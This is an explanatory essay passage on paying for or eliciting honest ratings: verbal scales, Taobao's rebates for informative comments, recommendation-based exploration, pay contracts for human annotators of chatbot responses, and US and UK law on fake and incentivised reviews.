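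Better questions can help too. Garg and Johari analysed a trial of verbal rating scales that involved no payment but made each rating more informative. Clients were up to 30.8% more likely to rehire a freelancer after giving the top answer on a verbal scale than after giving the top number of stars. The verbal ratings also didn't inflate during the test, whereas ratings under a new star system on the same site had inflated by about 0.3 points over a similar period. A platform with more informative ratings has to buy fewer of them. Words such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired" could plausibly also make a paid customer less willing to exaggerate, but the trial did not test this.

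### Taobao's rebates for informative feedback

To guarantee the rebate, Taobao has the seller deposit the money in advance and freezes it. Taobao uses an algorithm to decide whether a comment is informative enough to earn the rebate, based on the comment's length and content, including whether it mentions the product's key features.

Li and colleagues studied phones, memory cards, cosmetic masks and jeans over six months. When a seller offered a rebate on a product, the share of sales that led to a comment of at least 24 Chinese characters rose by about 7 percentage points, compared with an average of 21%. The share of ratings that were positive fell by 0.16 points.

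That is weaker evidence against inflation than it looks. On average, 98.9% of a product's ratings were already positive, so the share could have risen by at most about one percentage point. Taobao's scale has only three levels, so a buyer who becomes slightly more generous may still give the same rating. Sellers also chose when to offer a rebate, so a change in their service at the same time could have hidden an effect. Finally, the algorithm checks whether a comment is informative, not whether it is honest, so a buyer could describe the fabric and fit of her jeans at length and leave out the broken zip.

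The scheme may be more useful for getting customers to try unproven sellers. A rebate raised a product's sales by nearly 30%, about as much as a 9% price cut. In the 2020 journal version, Li and colleagues put the increase at 36%. A seller was more likely to offer rebates while its rating grade was low, and the odds fell by about 16% with each grade it gained. Rebates therefore tended to support sellers with little feedback, and the platform didn't have to pay for them.

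Much of the increase seems to come from buyers who treat the rebate as a sign of quality. Ratings without any comment rose by about 14%, even though they can't earn a rebate. Sellers with more positive ratings were also more likely to offer rebates, so the buyers' inference was reasonable. But a rebate signals quality only if bad sellers don't offer one too. Lingfang Li, who proposed the scheme, had earlier modelled a market in which both good and bad sellers offer rebates, so buyers can't use the offer to tell them apart. Buyers can still identify the bad sellers from honest feedback, which gives those sellers a reason to improve.

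### Recommendations in place of money

If a platform can persuade customers to try an unproven product without paying them, payment can't distort their ratings. Che and Hörner proposed doing this for a single new product by mixing a few experimental recommendations in with the sincere ones. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) extended the approach to bandit problems in general.

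Suppose customers believe that a familiar product is equally likely to deserve 4.6 stars or 3.8, and they expect 4.0 from a new one. Left alone, they all buy the familiar product, which they expect to deserve 4.2. The site learns from the first buyers which of the two values is correct, but shows later customers only a recommendation. If the familiar product turns out to deserve 3.8, the site recommends the new one to everybody, and each customer expects to gain 0.2 stars. If it deserves 4.6, the site still recommends the new product to a random share p of customers, who each lose 0.6 stars in expectation. A customer who is told to buy the new product doesn't know which case she is in. Following the advice is worth her while if

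0.5 × 0.2 ≥ 0.5 × p × 0.6,

so the site can use up to a third of its customers for exploration.

Mansour and colleagues proved that a platform can turn any bandit algorithm into one whose recommendations customers want to follow, and that this multiplies regret by only a constant. The constant depends on customers' initial beliefs and can be large. The method also fails in some cases. For example, if the familiar product were certain to deserve at least 4.1 stars, no result would make the new one look better, and nobody would follow a recommendation to buy it.

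The method also requires the platform to keep its ratings secret. Customers who can see an average of 4.6 next to the familiar product will ignore advice to buy something else, and most shops display such averages prominently. Customers must also trust the platform and reason correctly about its motives. The resulting ratings are organic, so payment does not shift them, but they still overrepresent people who like to write reviews.

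### Contracts for annotators

Annotators who compare chatbot responses for a living have to be paid, so their employer can only choose how to pay them. Many employers mix in tasks with known answers and check whether the annotator gets them right. This works for labelling pictures of cats, but there is usually no correct answer to check against when annotators are asked which of two responses they prefer.

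*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for an employer to assess an annotator. The employer can have experts judge some of the same pairs and see how often the annotator agrees with them, or it can check whether she agrees with herself. In the paper's model, an annotator either considers a pair carefully or picks at random, and her quality is the share of pairs she considers carefully.

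Checking whether an annotator agrees with herself can reveal carelessness sooner than checking whether she agrees with an expert. Suppose a careful annotator always repeats her choice but agrees with the expert on only 75% of pairs because their tastes differ. If she becomes careless on 30% of her tasks, her agreement with the expert drops from 75% to 67.5%, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck. Her agreement with herself drops from 100% to about 75%, so the employer needs far fewer checks to notice. Checking self-consistency also gives her no reason to imitate the expert's taste.

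The second question is how to turn the checks into pay. Under a *binary* contract, the annotator gets a bonus if her score passes a threshold. Under a *linear* one, her pay rises steadily with her score. Liu and colleagues measured how far each falls short of what the employer could achieve if it saw the annotator's care directly. With n checks, and I standing for how much each check reveals, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

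1 / √(I × n × log n) for a binary contract and 1 / (I × n) for a linear one.

Going from 100 checks to 1,000 divides the shortfall by about four under the binary contract and by ten under the linear one, and no other contract improves faster than the linear one. Earlier theory favoured the binary contract, but it assumed that workers choose between a few fixed levels of effort. Real annotators can adjust their effort gradually, and under a binary contract extra care earns an annotator nothing once she is almost sure of her bonus.

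These contracts address only carelessness that looks random. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either is consistent and would collect the full payment. A careful annotator may contradict herself when two answers are almost equally good, and she would then lose money for responding honestly. She could also keep notes of her earlier choices to stay consistent.

### What the law forbids

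Since 21 October 2024, the US FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* has banned fake reviews, the buying of positive or negative reviews, and undisclosed reviews by certain company insiders. According to Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025), each violation can cost up to $53,088, and a reward can break the rule even if the seller only implies that the review has to be favourable. "Tell us what you loved and get $5 off" could therefore be risky even though it doesn't mention stars.

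The FTC first acted publicly under the rule in December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name. Legal 500's *FTC’s Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) describes two lawsuits over fake reviews that followed in October 2026. The FTC invokes the rule only in the case against Digital Forensics. It alleges that the company had employees post fake praise and paid outsiders, including some rideshare drivers, to write more. Neither lawsuit concerns real customers who received a discount for giving five stars.

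British law puts more weight on disclosure. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 makes it automatically unfair to submit or commission a fake review, or one that conceals an incentive, as RPC's *CMA launches 5 x investigations into fake and misleading review practices* explains. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps to prevent and remove such reviews. These duties extend to overall ratings and rankings, so a site can't hide undisclosed paid reviews inside an average. A business may still pay for reviews if it makes the payment clear to readers, as HSF Kramer's *CMA launches first investigations into fake and misleading reviews* (2026) notes.

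These provisions took effect in April 2025. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces them, checked more than 100 publishers of reviews and then wrote to 54 firms, 90% of which made changes. In March 2026 the CMA opened five investigations. Its *Pasta Evangelists* (2026) describes an investigation into whether that company offered customers discounts on future orders for five-star reviews on delivery apps without disclosing this. The CMA has made no finding against the company. All five investigations were still open in mid-October 2026, when Cochrane (2026) promised an update "in the coming months" in *Direct consumer enforcement*.

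A review can comply with both sets of rules and still be biased. If a shop offers every customer $5 for a review of any kind and labels the reviews clearly, the payment can still cause drift and change who responds. Amazon's free-product reviews were inflated even though they carried disclosures.

A label at least lets readers give a paid review less weight. Software that averages star ratings can do the same only if the platform includes the label with the rating.
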